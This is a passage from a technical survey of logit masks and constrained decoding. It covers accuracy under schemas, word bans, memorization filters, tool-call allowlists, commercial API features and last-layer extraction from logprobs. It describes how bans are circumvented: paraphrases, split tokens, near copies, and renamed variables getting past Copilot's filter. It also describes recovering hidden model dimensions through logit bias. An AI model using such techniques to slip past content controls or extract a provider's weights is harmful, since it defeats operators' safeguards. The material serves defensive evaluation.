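The two-call method needs no access to logits, so a customer of a closed model can use it if the provider enforces schemas. The customer asks for a free-text answer, then sends it back with a schema. In-Writing requires a server that can switch the mask on partway through a response. With either method, the final object can be wrong even when the reasoning is right, as with "oya". If the draft is wrong, the object is still valid but contains a wrong answer.

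### Small, large and frontier models

The experiments give good reason not to make models under about 3 billion parameters answer in a schema that leaves no room for reasoning. These models often can't solve the problem without writing out the steps, and a mask turns their visible failures into valid objects with wrong contents. However, in the main experiment of *The Constraint Tax*, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 gave more correct answers with the mask, because its unmasked JSON was so often invalid.

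Among larger open-weight models, the choice of model matters at least as much as its size. *Harmful or Beneficial?* compared reasoning inside masked JSON with reasoning in free text before a masked answer. These are the scores on the last-letter task:

| Model | Reasoning inside masked JSON | Free reasoning, then masked JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
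| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

Llama3-8B, from 2024, almost completely failed when answering in JSON, while a newer model half its size lost only 3 points. *The Format Tax* also measured a larger loss in a larger model. When the prompt requested a format but no mask enforced it, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost an average of 5.8 points and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 lost only 3.5.

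Of the 2026 studies, only the one by Lee and colleagues tested commercial models, and it covered four. The oldest, gpt-5-nano, lost 5.2 points on average when the prompt asked for a format. The other three, gpt-5.4-nano, claude-haiku-4.5 and grok-4.1-fast, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. When the provider enforced JSON, claude-haiku-4.5 and grok-4.1-fast still did slightly better than in free text. Their makers may have trained them on structured output, but outsiders can't verify this.

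Enforcing other formats could still sharply reduce accuracy. When OpenAI's service enforced an XML grammar, gpt-5.4-nano's accuracy on maths fell by 59 points, compared with less than 3 when the prompt only asked for XML. The model wrote filler such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." instead of a solution. With the same prompt and grammar, the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% and gpt-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars. Customers can't inspect the engine or the full prompt, so they can't rule out a fault in the service.

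None of the studies tested a frontier model. All four commercial models are the cheaper, faster members of their families, and the open-weight models have at most 32 billion parameters. Most of the schemas had only one or two fields, and most of the tasks had short answers that a grader could check. A frontier model that reasons before it answers would probably lose little accuracy from a mask on a simple JSON answer, since weaker models lose little under those conditions. The collapse of gpt-5.4-nano is reason enough to measure accuracy before relying on a mask for a large schema or an unusual grammar.

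## Experiments that use masks to forbid content or actions

Besides enforcing a format, as in those experiments, masks can forbid particular content or actions. The soundness proof still holds, but it guarantees only that the model won't output the forbidden strings. The protection therefore depends on how closely those strings match the harm the operator wants to prevent.

### Banning the word "Paris"

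An operator who wants to stop a model from naming Paris can't do so by setting the logit of the token "Paris" to minus infinity, because the model can spell the word with other tokens, such as "Par" and "is". Banning those tokens everywhere would also block "is", which most English texts use.

A finite automaton that reads bytes solves the spelling problem. It keeps track of how much of the word the text currently ends with, and the mask depends on that state:

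| The text ends with | Forbidden tokens include | Allowed tokens include |
|---|---|---|
| no part of the word | "Paris", " Parisian" | "Par", "P", "is" |
| "P" | "aris" | "ar", "eru" |
| "Par" | "is", "ish" | "k", "ma", "i" |
| "Pari" | "s" | "ty" |

The engine needs no lookahead, because any text that doesn't yet contain the word can end at that point. No prompt can make the model output the word's five letters in a row.

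The ban also blocks "Parish" at the start of a sentence, and a version that ignored capital letters would block "comparison". The ban can cause false statements too. When asked for the capital of France, the model may pick "Par" as the first piece of "Paris". The mask then forbids "is", so the model may answer "Parma".

The model can also still convey the answer by writing "the French capital", "the City of Light", "P-a-r-i-s", or the city's name in Russian. The operator can add each of these to the automaton, but nobody can list every way of referring to a city. Some of these additions would block harmless sentences, such as one about French capital markets.

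### Banned labels in a sentiment test

*Harmful or Beneficial?* includes a small experiment on whether meaning survives a ban. Four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters classified film reviews from the IMDb website, and the prompt told them to answer "Positive" or "Negative". In one condition, a mask excluded both labels and permitted only ten substitutes. Five were favorable, such as "Good" and "Enjoyable", and five unfavorable, such as "Bad" and "Disappointing". In another, the mask permitted only the two labels, which changed the share of correct classifications by at most 0.2 points. The substitutes lowered it more:

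| Model | Correct with only the ten substitutes | Correct with no mask | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.8% | 94.6% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4% | 92.6% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.8% | 89.6% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76.0% | 81.6% | 5.6 |

With the substitutes, the violation rate was zero by construction, but most of the information still got through. If half the reviews were positive, as in the full IMDb dataset, guessing would score 50%. On that assumption, the models kept about four fifths of their advantage over guessing.

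*Harmful or Beneficial?* describes the test as preliminary and the result as promising for content filtering, since a model can give a useful answer without the prohibited words. That makes sense if the words themselves are the problem, as with slurs, but the same result is a failure for an operator who wants to keep the verdict secret. However, the mask made the verdict easy to convey because every permitted word expressed one, so the test doesn't show how well models find substitutes on their own.

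### Blocking copied training text

A string ban fits better when the exact wording is the problem, such as when language models reproduce long passages from their training data, which may be private or under copyright. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a mask called MemFree that is designed to prevent this. At each step, MemFree checks whether the next token would complete a sequence of a fixed length, such as ten tokens, that occurs in the training data. If so, it sets that token's probability to zero.

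Searching the training data itself at every step would be too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that detects every sequence stored in it but occasionally also flags one that isn't. MemFree may therefore block some original text, but it never lets a stored sequence through. For the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training set, a filter with all ten-token sequences took up 40.5 gigabytes. Storing only sequences that occurred more than once reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes but left out passages that occurred once. Shorter sequences catch more copied fragments but also block common phrases.

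Even with exact copies blocked, the models still leaked training text as near copies, with a spelling mistake, different punctuation, or "&" in place of "and". To estimate how much a filter for exact copies misses, Ippolito and colleagues counted memorized outputs from models without the mask. Including close matches as much as doubled the count, so such a filter could miss up to half of memorized outputs. They caution that their threshold for a close match may be too loose or too strict.

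Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in a commercial product. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When the prompt contained the original first lines of a well-known function from the video game Quake, Copilot withheld the rest. When the prompt used French variable names instead, it completed the function in the same style.

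A later paper, *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024), rated MemFree more favorably as a practical measure. It tested several methods on models that had the protected text in their input. On average, MemFree and a simple instruction in the system prompt both reduced copying while keeping the models useful and fast. In two sets of results on news articles, models with MemFree ran at 92% and 99% of their normal speed.

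A mask could also block near copies, but it would need a definition of "near". *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) used a limit of five edits between the output and the original. Some clearly memorized outputs exceeded that limit because of punctuation and formatting. A looser limit would catch more of these but also block more original writing.

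*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models memorize abstract internal states as well as sequences of tokens, which suggests a deeper reason why string bans are insufficient. In one experiment, a model that had not been trained on a passage produced parts of it after an intervention that used a second model, which had memorized the passage.

### Hard and soft bans on "Wait" and "Hmm"

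Some bans target a word because it often accompanies an unwanted behavior. Models that reason before they answer often write "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" and then recheck work that was already correct. In *CALM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to save tokens by masking these three words.

Their software prompts the model for a trial answer after each reasoning step, without adding that answer to the reasoning. Once several trial answers in a row agree, the software turns on the mask. The mask blocks every token that would complete one of the three words after the current text, as the "Paris" automaton does.

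Liu and colleagues compared a hard ban with a soft one. The soft ban adds a bias that grows with $c$, the number of banned words the model has written since the mask turned on:

$$\eta(c) = -10\,(1-\rho^{c}), \quad 0 < \rho < 1$$

The first banned word carries no penalty, because $\eta(0)$ is zero. If $\rho$ is 0.5, for example, the bias is -5 after one banned word and -7.5 after two, and it approaches -10. These are the averages for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on five sets of maths and science problems:

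| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 64.6% | 8,254 |
| Soft ban | 66.5% | 6,518 |
| Hard ban | 65.7% | 6,192 |

The soft ban scored slightly higher than the hard ban on four of the five sets and slightly lower on the fifth. A soft ban is good enough here because an extra "Wait" only adds some computing time.

The banned words were also only loosely connected to the behavior. In a pilot test on competition maths, suppressing them after the trial answers agreed reduced the tokens that followed by about 20%, so most of the extra reasoning continued without them. Liu and colleagues wanted some of it to continue, because stopping at the first agreement gave 46.0% correct answers, compared with 56.4% for the full reasoning. But the mask would have failed as a prohibition on rechecking, since the model could still write "But" or "However".

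Operators are not the only people who choose constraints, and one chosen by a user can also work against a model's refusals.

### Tool calls limited to a list of names

Masking a string blocks its effect much more reliably when a program acts on the output. If a model calls a tool, the program that runs the call looks for an exact name, so a paraphrase of the name does nothing. The operator can also list the permitted calls and mask everything else, which removes the need to anticipate every harmful string.

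Zhang and colleagues build such lists from the environment in which the output will run. For git, a tool that manages versions of code, the list holds the branches (parallel versions) in the current repository. For a database query, it holds the columns of the table. They compared a grammar that accepts any name in these positions with one that accepts only listed names:

| Task and model size | Outputs with a nonexistent name, any name accepted | Success, any name accepted | Success, only listed names accepted |
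|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a git branch, 0.6B | 8 of 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Query a database, 0.6B | 90 of 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Program network equipment in P4, 0.6B | 8 of 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Program a graphics chip in TileLang, 0.6B | 12 of 12 | 0% | 75% |
| Program a graphics chip in TileLang, 27B | 12 of 12 | 0% | 67% |

With the list, no output contained a nonexistent name. The remaining TileLang failures had other causes, such as settings that the compiler rejected.

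The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the list, because a grammar that demands a name but accepts any string is a poor starting point. The same small model did much better with no mask at all. Zhang and colleagues tested the alternatives on 60 database questions:

| Method | Nonexistent columns | Correct results | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar that accepts any name | 60 | 0% | 20.8 |
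| No mask | 11 | 70.0% | 22.9 |
| No mask, permitted columns listed in the prompt | 4 | 93.3% | 17.2 |
| No mask, up to four attempts | 5 | 90.0% | 40.0 |
| Mask with the permitted columns | 0 | 100% | 6.6 |

A good prompt therefore produced most of the gain, and the mask removed the last few errors. Another weakness of retries is that they depend on error messages. In CMake, a tool for building software, 8 of the 11 kinds of error that Zhang and colleagues observed produced no message. For example, CMake treated a misspelled variable as an empty string.

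The mask also depends on its list being available during generation. If a list is empty, Zhang and colleagues' system can fall back to the grammar that accepts any name, so that the model can continue. That is sensible for a coding assistant, but a safety control should stop generation instead.

An operator can get the same guarantee about actions without a mask by having the program that runs the calls reject every name and value outside the list. With a mask, the model always produces a call that will run. This avoids failed attempts, but it can also turn a harmless failure into a wrong action.

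### Permitted calls that are still wrong

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a repository has the branches "main", "dev", "release-2.0" and "hotfix-login". If a user asks for a change to release 2.0 and the model switches to "main", the branch is on the list but the change goes to the wrong version. Their git test would have counted this as a success because it checked only that the branch existed, so with the list in place, all eight outputs were bound to pass. The database test was stricter because it compared the rows that each query returned with the correct ones.

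Limits on argument values can reduce the damage from a wrong tool call. Suppose the online shop gives its model a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount. A mask can permit only the orders of the customer in the conversation, and only amounts up to the price paid. The model then can't refund another customer's order or pay out $5,000 for a $50 purchase. But it can still refund an order that arrived in perfect condition, because the order number and the amount are the same whether or not the customer is owed a refund.

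The list should also include a way to take no action or to pass the case to a person, so that the mask doesn't force a refund.

Calls that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. An assistant may need permission to read private files and send email, but emailing a private file's contents to an outsider is a leak. A mask that depends on earlier calls could forbid all email after the model has read a private file. This would prevent the leak, but it would also block any legitimate email the user wanted to send about the file.

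### Type-checked code

Programs are also outputs that act, but there are too many acceptable programs to list, so a mask has to test them against a rule. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) used the type rules of the programming language TypeScript in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. In the programs they examined, type errors caused 94% of compilation failures on average, and syntax errors caused 6%.

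One example is the unfinished line `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. A syntax mask would let the model close the parenthesis, which produces a type error. The type checker searches for operations that turn a number into text, so it permits `.toString()` but not the parenthesis. Testing the whole vocabulary this way was so slow that every task exceeded the five-minute limit. The engine therefore tests only the token that the sampler draws, and draws again if the token fails. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. The method still increased the median time per program by 39% on one set of programming tasks and 52% on another.

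Mündler and colleagues reported fewer compilation failures for all six models they tested. On the HumanEval programming tasks, the share of programs that failed to compile fell from 16% to 7% for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, and from 2.7% to 0.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. The share of correct programs also rose slightly.

However, they used the mask only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without it. The experiment therefore compares one unmasked attempt with an unmasked attempt plus a masked retry of the failures. An unmasked retry might also have fixed some of them.

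*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* repeated the test with the same checker and models but kept the mask on throughout. The table gives the share of correct programs on HumanEval in both experiments:

| Model | Original test, no mask | Original test, masked retry | New test, no mask | New test, mask throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
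| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

The new figures are averages over ten runs at a temperature of 0.1. For Qwen2.5 32B, even the share of programs that failed to compile rose, from 1.9% to 9.1%.

The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so it blocks some valid programs, such as those that refer to a function before defining it. When the mask blocks the natural continuation, the model may write unusual code and never finish. Mündler and colleagues saw this when CodeLlama began to call `.sort` on a number. The mask forced it to write `.toString` instead, and it then kept adding text operations without finishing. Apart from outputs that ran out of time or tokens, only 0.69% of the masked programs in the new test were invalid.

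*The Alignment Problem* also tested masks that check only syntax. When the rules covered the whole target language, the mask increased correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete rules reduced correctness by up to 97%. A mask that blocks too much can therefore result in very few working programs, even though it rarely lets an invalid one through.

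Type rules also have little to do with harm. A program that deletes a user's files can pass every type check.

### Rules for secure code

Masks work well for security rules about names or fixed patterns. Models sometimes invent software package names, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the same invented names recur often enough for attackers to exploit them. An attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for someone to run the generated code. A mask that permits only packages the operator has vetted keeps invented names out of the code's import lines.

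A grammar can also require every database query to be fixed text with placeholders for the user's data. This prevents most SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a command into a form and the database runs it.

Banning a dangerous function by name is less reliable. In languages such as Python, a running program can assemble a function's name from fragments and call it, so the forbidden name never appears in the code. This is the same as the "Paris" problem, and a list of permitted functions solves it only if the list excludes the tools for building such calls.

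Other security flaws involve no suspicious name or pattern. For example, a web page that should show an invoice only to the customer who received it needs a permission check in the right place. No general mask can verify that check, because its correctness depends on the rest of the program, the database and the company's rules.

### Robot plans and temporal logic

For a robot, safety often depends on the order of actions. Temporal logic is a formal language for writing rules about order, such as "do not enter the lab until the laser is off". Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until".

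If the model writes its plan as a sequence of actions from a fixed list, a small automaton can enforce this rule. The mask forbids `enter_lab` until the plan contains `switch_off_laser`. If the plan later contains `switch_on_laser`, the automaton returns to its first state and forbids `enter_lab` again. The rule as written still allows a plan in which the robot enters the lab and switches the laser on while it is inside, so the operator also needs a rule that the robot must leave before the laser is switched on.

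A rule that something must eventually happen, such as "eventually deliver the sample", is a liveness property. The mask can only prevent the plan from ending before it includes the delivery.

Enforcing these rules requires an engine that tracks earlier actions, which a simple list of permitted names doesn't do. When Zhang and colleagues tested their lists on a private programming library, the lists excluded 13 of the 15 kinds of error the researchers observed. The remaining errors, which the lists couldn't exclude, involved the meaning of values or the order of calls.

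Even a complete set of rules constrains only the plan. The mask can guarantee that `switch_off_laser` comes before `enter_lab`, but if the switch is jammed, a robot following a valid plan will still enter the lab with the laser on. The robot's controller therefore has to check a sensor to confirm that the laser is off before opening the door.

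## What commercial services allow a customer to constrain

Masks can work on closed models, even though a mask needs the logits and only the provider has them. Nanonets' *Commercial APIs* explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run masks on their own servers and sell them as a feature, although the same guide also repeats the common claim that masks don't work on closed models.

Customers of a closed model can therefore constrain its output with a mask, but only in the forms the provider offers. They cannot apply any other rule or inspect the mask.

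### Levels of access

Services differ in how much of the generation loop they open to customers:

| What the customer gets | What the customer can enforce during generation | Who runs the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | nothing | nobody |
| A JSON schema | field names, types, listed values, simple limits | the provider |
| A regular expression or grammar | any format that the provider's engine accepts | the provider |
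| A bias on listed tokens | nothing strictly, but tokens can become very rare or very common | nobody (the provider adds the bias) |
| Logprobs of a few top tokens | in principle any rule, at one request per token | the customer |
| Code that changes every logit at every step | any rule that the code can compute | the customer, on a server they control |

Schemas and grammars preserve the soundness guarantee if the provider's engine enforces them exactly. They cover most formatting needs, but they can't express every mask used in the earlier experiments. MemFree, for example, looks up each candidate token in a filter of up to 40 gigabytes, which no customer could send as a grammar.

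A bias applies to the same tokens at every step, so it can't forbid "is" only after "Par", as the "Paris" automaton does. To get a one-word verdict, a developer can add a large bias to "approve" and "deny" and cut the response off after one token, since the model would otherwise keep repeating the two words.

Customers could use logprobs to run a mask on their own computers. The customer's program requests one token along with its most likely alternatives, discards the inadmissible ones, picks from the rest, and sends the extended text back for the next token. This is a hard control, since the program never picks a forbidden token. But a 500-token answer takes 500 requests, and the service has to continue an unfinished answer exactly where it stopped. The method also fails when none of the reported tokens is admissible, as happened in some of PICARD's searches.

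### JSON schemas at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, which recommends the July 2026 model GPT-5.6 for new projects, describes the parts of the schema language that the company enforces. A schema can specify permitted values, give a pattern for a text field, require a standard format such as a date or an email address, and limit numbers and the length of lists. OpenAI added number ranges in May 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2026), so the online shop can now enforce its maximum refund of 100.50.

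Other rules restrict the shape of the schema. The whole answer must be an object, and every object must forbid extra fields and require all of its own. To make a field optional in practice, a developer has to let its value be "null". A schema can have up to 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting and a total of 1,000 listed values that fields may take, so it could not list every product in a catalogue of 20,000.

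The model writes the fields in schema order, so if the shop wants the model to give its reasons before it decides, the reasons field has to come before "decision".

If the developer has turned on strict mode, OpenAI rejects an unsupported schema with an error, which is the safe response for a hard control. Without that setting, a tool's schema may not be a hard control. OpenAI's *Function calling*, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), describes the defaults. In the older Chat Completions interface, the model follows a tool's schema only as well as it can. The newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema to strict mode. If the conversion fails, the service processes the request without enforcing the schema and marks the tool "strict: false" in its response, which a developer could easily miss.

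OpenAI offers weaker guarantees for fine-tuned models. It doesn't support patterns, number ranges or limits on list length for them, and it turns strict mode off for any turn where the model calls several functions. A developer can keep strict mode on by allowing only one call per turn.

### Grammars for OpenAI's tool calls

OpenAI also accepts regular expressions and context-free grammars, but only for the input to a "custom tool", which takes plain text instead of a JSON object. A developer who wants to apply a grammar to the reply itself has to make the model call a tool and then show the tool's input to the user.

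OpenAI says it uses llguidance to enforce these grammars. Since llguidance is open source, customers can test which strings a grammar permits on their own copy, which would catch mistakes in the grammar. This test wouldn't show which version OpenAI runs, or whether the server applied the mask to a particular response.

OpenAI's service accepts grammars written in a variant of Lark that lacks some features, such as templates and most imports. It may also reject a grammar as too complex. OpenAI warns that an awkward grammar can make the model produce long, repetitive output that fits the grammar but makes no sense.

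One of OpenAI's own examples shows how easily a grammar can go wrong. The tool's description specifies 24-hour format, but its regular expression requires a 12-hour time such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM". If a user asks for 17:00 and the model follows the description, it may write "1", after which the expression forbids "7". The expression does allow "1PM", so the output can be valid but four hours too early. The expression also permits "August 99th" and doesn't allow minutes.

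API customers can also limit which tools the model may call in each request, which lets them enforce some rules that depend on earlier actions. For example, after an assistant has read a private file, the customer's program can leave the email tool out of every later request. This requires no grammar because the program regains control between tool calls.

### Refusals and incomplete answers

OpenAI advertises structured outputs as removing the need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. The same guide nevertheless lists several cases in which the response doesn't fit the schema:

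- The model refuses for safety reasons. The refusal arrives in a separate field, so a program can recognize it.
- The response reaches the token limit before the object is complete.
- OpenAI's content filter stops the response partway through.

The shop's program therefore has to handle responses other than "approve" and "deny". If it treats everything except "deny" as an approval, it will pay out money when the model refuses.

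The schema can also force an answer when none makes sense. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values to fill the fields if the input has nothing to do with the schema, and recommends telling the model to return empty values in that case.

OpenAI's older JSON mode requires valid JSON but no particular schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write spaces until it reaches the token limit, because JSON permits any amount of whitespace. As a crude safeguard, the service returns an error unless the word "JSON" appears somewhere in the conversation. Such loops can still occur with a schema. Willison reports in *OpenAI structured outputs* that OpenAI's Ted Sanders gave them in 2024 as one reason strict mode was not the default. Sanders wrote that failures under a mask were rarer but more catastrophic.

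### A user's report that logit bias had stopped working

A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported that logit bias no longer had any effect. The user asked several versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o yes-or-no questions, with a bias of +100 on "Yes" and -100 on "No". A working bias of +100 should have made the model write "Yes" over and over. Instead, when asked whether a carrot is a fruit, the model returned a normal JSON object with the answer "No". The result was the same with and without a schema.

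The user's code confirmed that the model had picked the exact token with the bias of -100, not a different spelling of the word. In one run, the logprob of "Yes" was 19.75 below that of "No", although the two biases together should have raised "Yes" by 200 relative to "No".

This report from one user doesn't prove that OpenAI had removed the feature. The published code also set top-p to 0.0001, which keeps only the most probable token. If OpenAI's server ran that filter before it added the bias, "No" was the only token left and no finite bias could have changed the answer. Repeating the test with top-p at 1 would distinguish between the two explanations.

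The cause matters little to a customer who relied on the bias, because the service accepted the setting, returned no error and still produced the word that the bias was supposed to suppress. The customer could have discovered this only by testing the outputs.

### Logprobs on models that reason

According to users, OpenAI's reasoning models have mostly not provided logprobs. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer lost them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, and someone replied that the restriction dates back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

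Some logprobs became available with GPT-5.1. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user compared four models and found that all of them returned the logprob of the sampled token. GPT-5.1 also returned logprobs for up to five top tokens, but requesting two or more from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 produced a server error. Another user later obtained 20 from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from GPT-5.4-mini.

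A third user report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, says that GPT-5.1 also stopped returning logprobs when a schema was on. It returned nine for a free-text reply and none with a schema, while GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. Logprobs are most informative when a mask is on. If a service computes them before masking, as vLLM does by default, a very low value shows that the mask forced a token the model would otherwise have been unlikely to produce.

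When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it said the model supports neither logprobs nor custom values for temperature and top-p. The release entry doesn't mention logit bias. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Customers who switch should test these settings again.

### Anthropic and Google

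According to a guide by Nanonets, customers of Anthropic and Google are in much the same position. The provider runs the mask, the customer can't access the logits, and complex schemas don't work. The guide dates from around 2025, judging by the models it names, and Nanonets is a software vendor rather than a neutral reviewer.

Earlier tests partly support this. Lee and colleagues ran claude-haiku-4.5 with JSON enforced by the provider. In late 2024, Google's Gemini service accepted most of the function descriptions in *JSONSchemaBench* but almost none of the more complex GitHub schemas. Neither result shows what Anthropic and Google enforce on Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which comparisons in Mynavi News suggest were their strongest competitors to OpenAI's models in November 2026.

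A customer can find out whether a service enforces a schema by testing each part of the schema language the application depends on. To test a refund limit of 100.50, for example, the customer can send many prompts that insist on a refund of 5,000, with and without that maximum in the schema. Any answer of 5,000 when the schema includes the maximum shows that the service did not enforce it.

### Companies that host open-weight models

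A customer of a hosted open-weight model can use only the functions that the hosting company chooses to offer, because the company runs the server, even though anyone can download the model's parameters.

Inference.net's *Structured Outputs* offers JSON schemas and a plain JSON mode, with the same request format as OpenAI. A shared format makes it easy to move an application between companies, but their engines may support different parts of the schema language. One service might enforce only part of a schema that another enforces in full, so developers have to rerun their tests when they switch.

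Other server software can offer customers more kinds of constraint. Hugging Face's server, Text Generation Inference, accepts regular expressions as well as JSON schemas and compiles them with Outlines, according to the company's *Guidance*. vLLM also accepts grammars, lists of choices and structural tags. A host that passes all of these options on to customers gives them more control over format than OpenAI does, because the grammar can apply to the reply itself.

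On a hosted vLLM server, a customer can at most switch on the logits processors that the host has installed. A customer who needs custom code, such as MemFree or a growing penalty on "Wait", has to persuade the host to install it, or rent a machine and run the server.

A customer using a hosted open-weight model can check the host's mask by running the same model and server software elsewhere and comparing the results. A difference wouldn't prove a fault, since the host may use other settings. Customers of a closed model can't make this comparison.

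### Substitutes for a mask of one's own

An API customer who needs a rule that the provider doesn't offer can often get a similar result by other means.

A customer can validate each answer and retry when it fails. If a fraction $p$ of answers pass and failures are independent, getting a passing answer takes $1/p$ requests on average, so an 80% pass rate adds 25% to the cost. The program needs a limit on attempts and a safe result for when they run out, such as sending the case to a person. When a mask lowers answer quality, Nanonets suggests generating without one first and using the provider's mask only to retry the answers that fail.

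The shop can write forty approved replies and have the model pick a number from 1 to 40. The shop's software then sends the matching reply. Buyers never see text written by the model, so this controls wording as strictly as a mask could, though the model can still pick the wrong reply.

OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available with GPT-6 Luna on October 22, 2026. The API answers up to 400 questions per request. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API* describes three kinds of answer: the probability that a statement is true, one option from a list, or a score on a scale. OpenAI recommends including an option such as "other" for cases that the list doesn't cover. The probability also replaces one common use of logprobs. For example, if the API returns a probability of 0.92 that a returned product is damaged, the shop can compare that with a threshold and send doubtful cases to a person.

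A customer can have the closed model answer in free text, then use a small open-weight model to rewrite that answer under a mask. The small model runs on the customer's own machine, so the customer can apply any rule. Reddy and colleagues' results suggest that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can be enough to format maths answers, although the drafts it rewrote came from an open-weight model.

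The formatter can also introduce errors, as in the "oya" example. Koo and colleagues' copying rule would help. If the mask permits only amounts that appear in the closed model's draft, the small model can't make up a refund amount, though it could still copy the price instead of the refund.

OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that their program already knows. For example, if a customer has selected an order, the refund tool doesn't need the model to provide an order number, because the program can supply it. The model then can't pass the wrong order number, even without logit masking.

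### Checking an output before it takes effect

If a shop's program runs an exact check on every finished output before acting on it, the shop never pays a forbidden refund. The check can't stop the model from writing one, but a forbidden refund does no harm until the program pays it. The shop also writes and runs the check itself, so the check is open to inspection, unlike the provider's mask.

The order of the checks can be simple:

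1. Confirm that the response ended normally and isn't a refusal.
2. Validate the object against the full schema, including any parts that the provider doesn't enforce.
3. Compare the values with the shop's own records, such as the price paid and the earlier refunds on the order.
4. Only then make the payment.

Step 3 often does more than a mask could. The schema limits refunds to 100.50, but the program can check the shop's records, which show that this buyer paid 50 and has already been refunded 20. It can also check a finished answer against rules that are too hard to apply to unfinished text, such as the type rules of a programming language.

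The guarantee holds only if nothing takes effect before the check. Many services can stream a response, sending it piece by piece while the model is still writing. If the shop shows those pieces to a buyer, a check at the end comes too late. The program has to hold the text back until it is complete, which makes the buyer wait.

Tools that run on the provider's servers raise the same problem. With an ordinary function call, OpenAI's service returns only the name and arguments, and the customer's program decides whether to run it. Since September 29, 2026, OpenAI's agents can also work in a browser that the company hosts. OpenAI says the customer's application approves access to websites and handles sign-in, but this is coarser than checking every action. On October 30, OpenAI added an optional review in which a model approves or denies some tool requests. A model can misjudge a request, so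 this review is a soft control. A customer who needs a hard control can get one by giving the model only functions that the customer's own program executes.

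## Why providers withhold logits, and what hosting a model costs

If a provider returned every logit at every step, customers could run any mask on their own computers. Providers of closed models don't offer this. One reason is that logits reveal part of the model.

### Five tokens and two hidden numbers

The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The last layer then multiplies that vector by a fixed table of weights with one row per token:

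$$\ell = W h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden vector, $W$ is the table and $\ell$ is the list of logits. The length of the hidden vector, called the model's hidden dimension or width, is much smaller than the number of logits. The LLaMA models of 2023 had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but hidden vectors of only 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

Take a model with five tokens and a width of two, so that $h = (a, b)$:

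| Token | How the last layer computes the logit | Prompt 1: $h = (1, 2)$ | Prompt 2: $h = (3, 1)$ | Prompt 3: $h = (2, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | $a$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "no" | $b$ | 2 | 1 | -1 |
| "maybe" | $a + b$ | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| "{" | $2a - b$ | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "the" | $b - a$ | 1 | -2 | -3 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the column for prompt 3 equals the column for prompt 2 minus the column for prompt 1. Every further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns. The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stops at two, and the outsider learns that the width is two.

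The outsider also learns how the logits depend on one another, for instance that the logit for "maybe" is always the sum of the logits for "yes" and "no". These dependencies determine the last layer except for the choice of coordinates. If the last layer's weights were twice as large and the hidden vectors half as long, the logits would be the same, so the outsider could not tell the two versions apart by querying the model.

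The argument also works for logprobs, because each token's logprob is its logit minus the same constant. Rounding errors keep the columns from being exact combinations of each other, so researchers look for the point where the remaining differences suddenly become tiny.

### The extraction studies of 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this principle on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They first tested it on six open-weight models, and for five of them their estimate was within about two of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 independent directions.

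No known commercial service returned all the logits, but OpenAI and Google returned the logprobs of a few top tokens and accepted a logit bias. A customer could use the bias to lift any token into the reported top tokens, then subtract the bias to get the token's original logit relative to another token's.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of the company's models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
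|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
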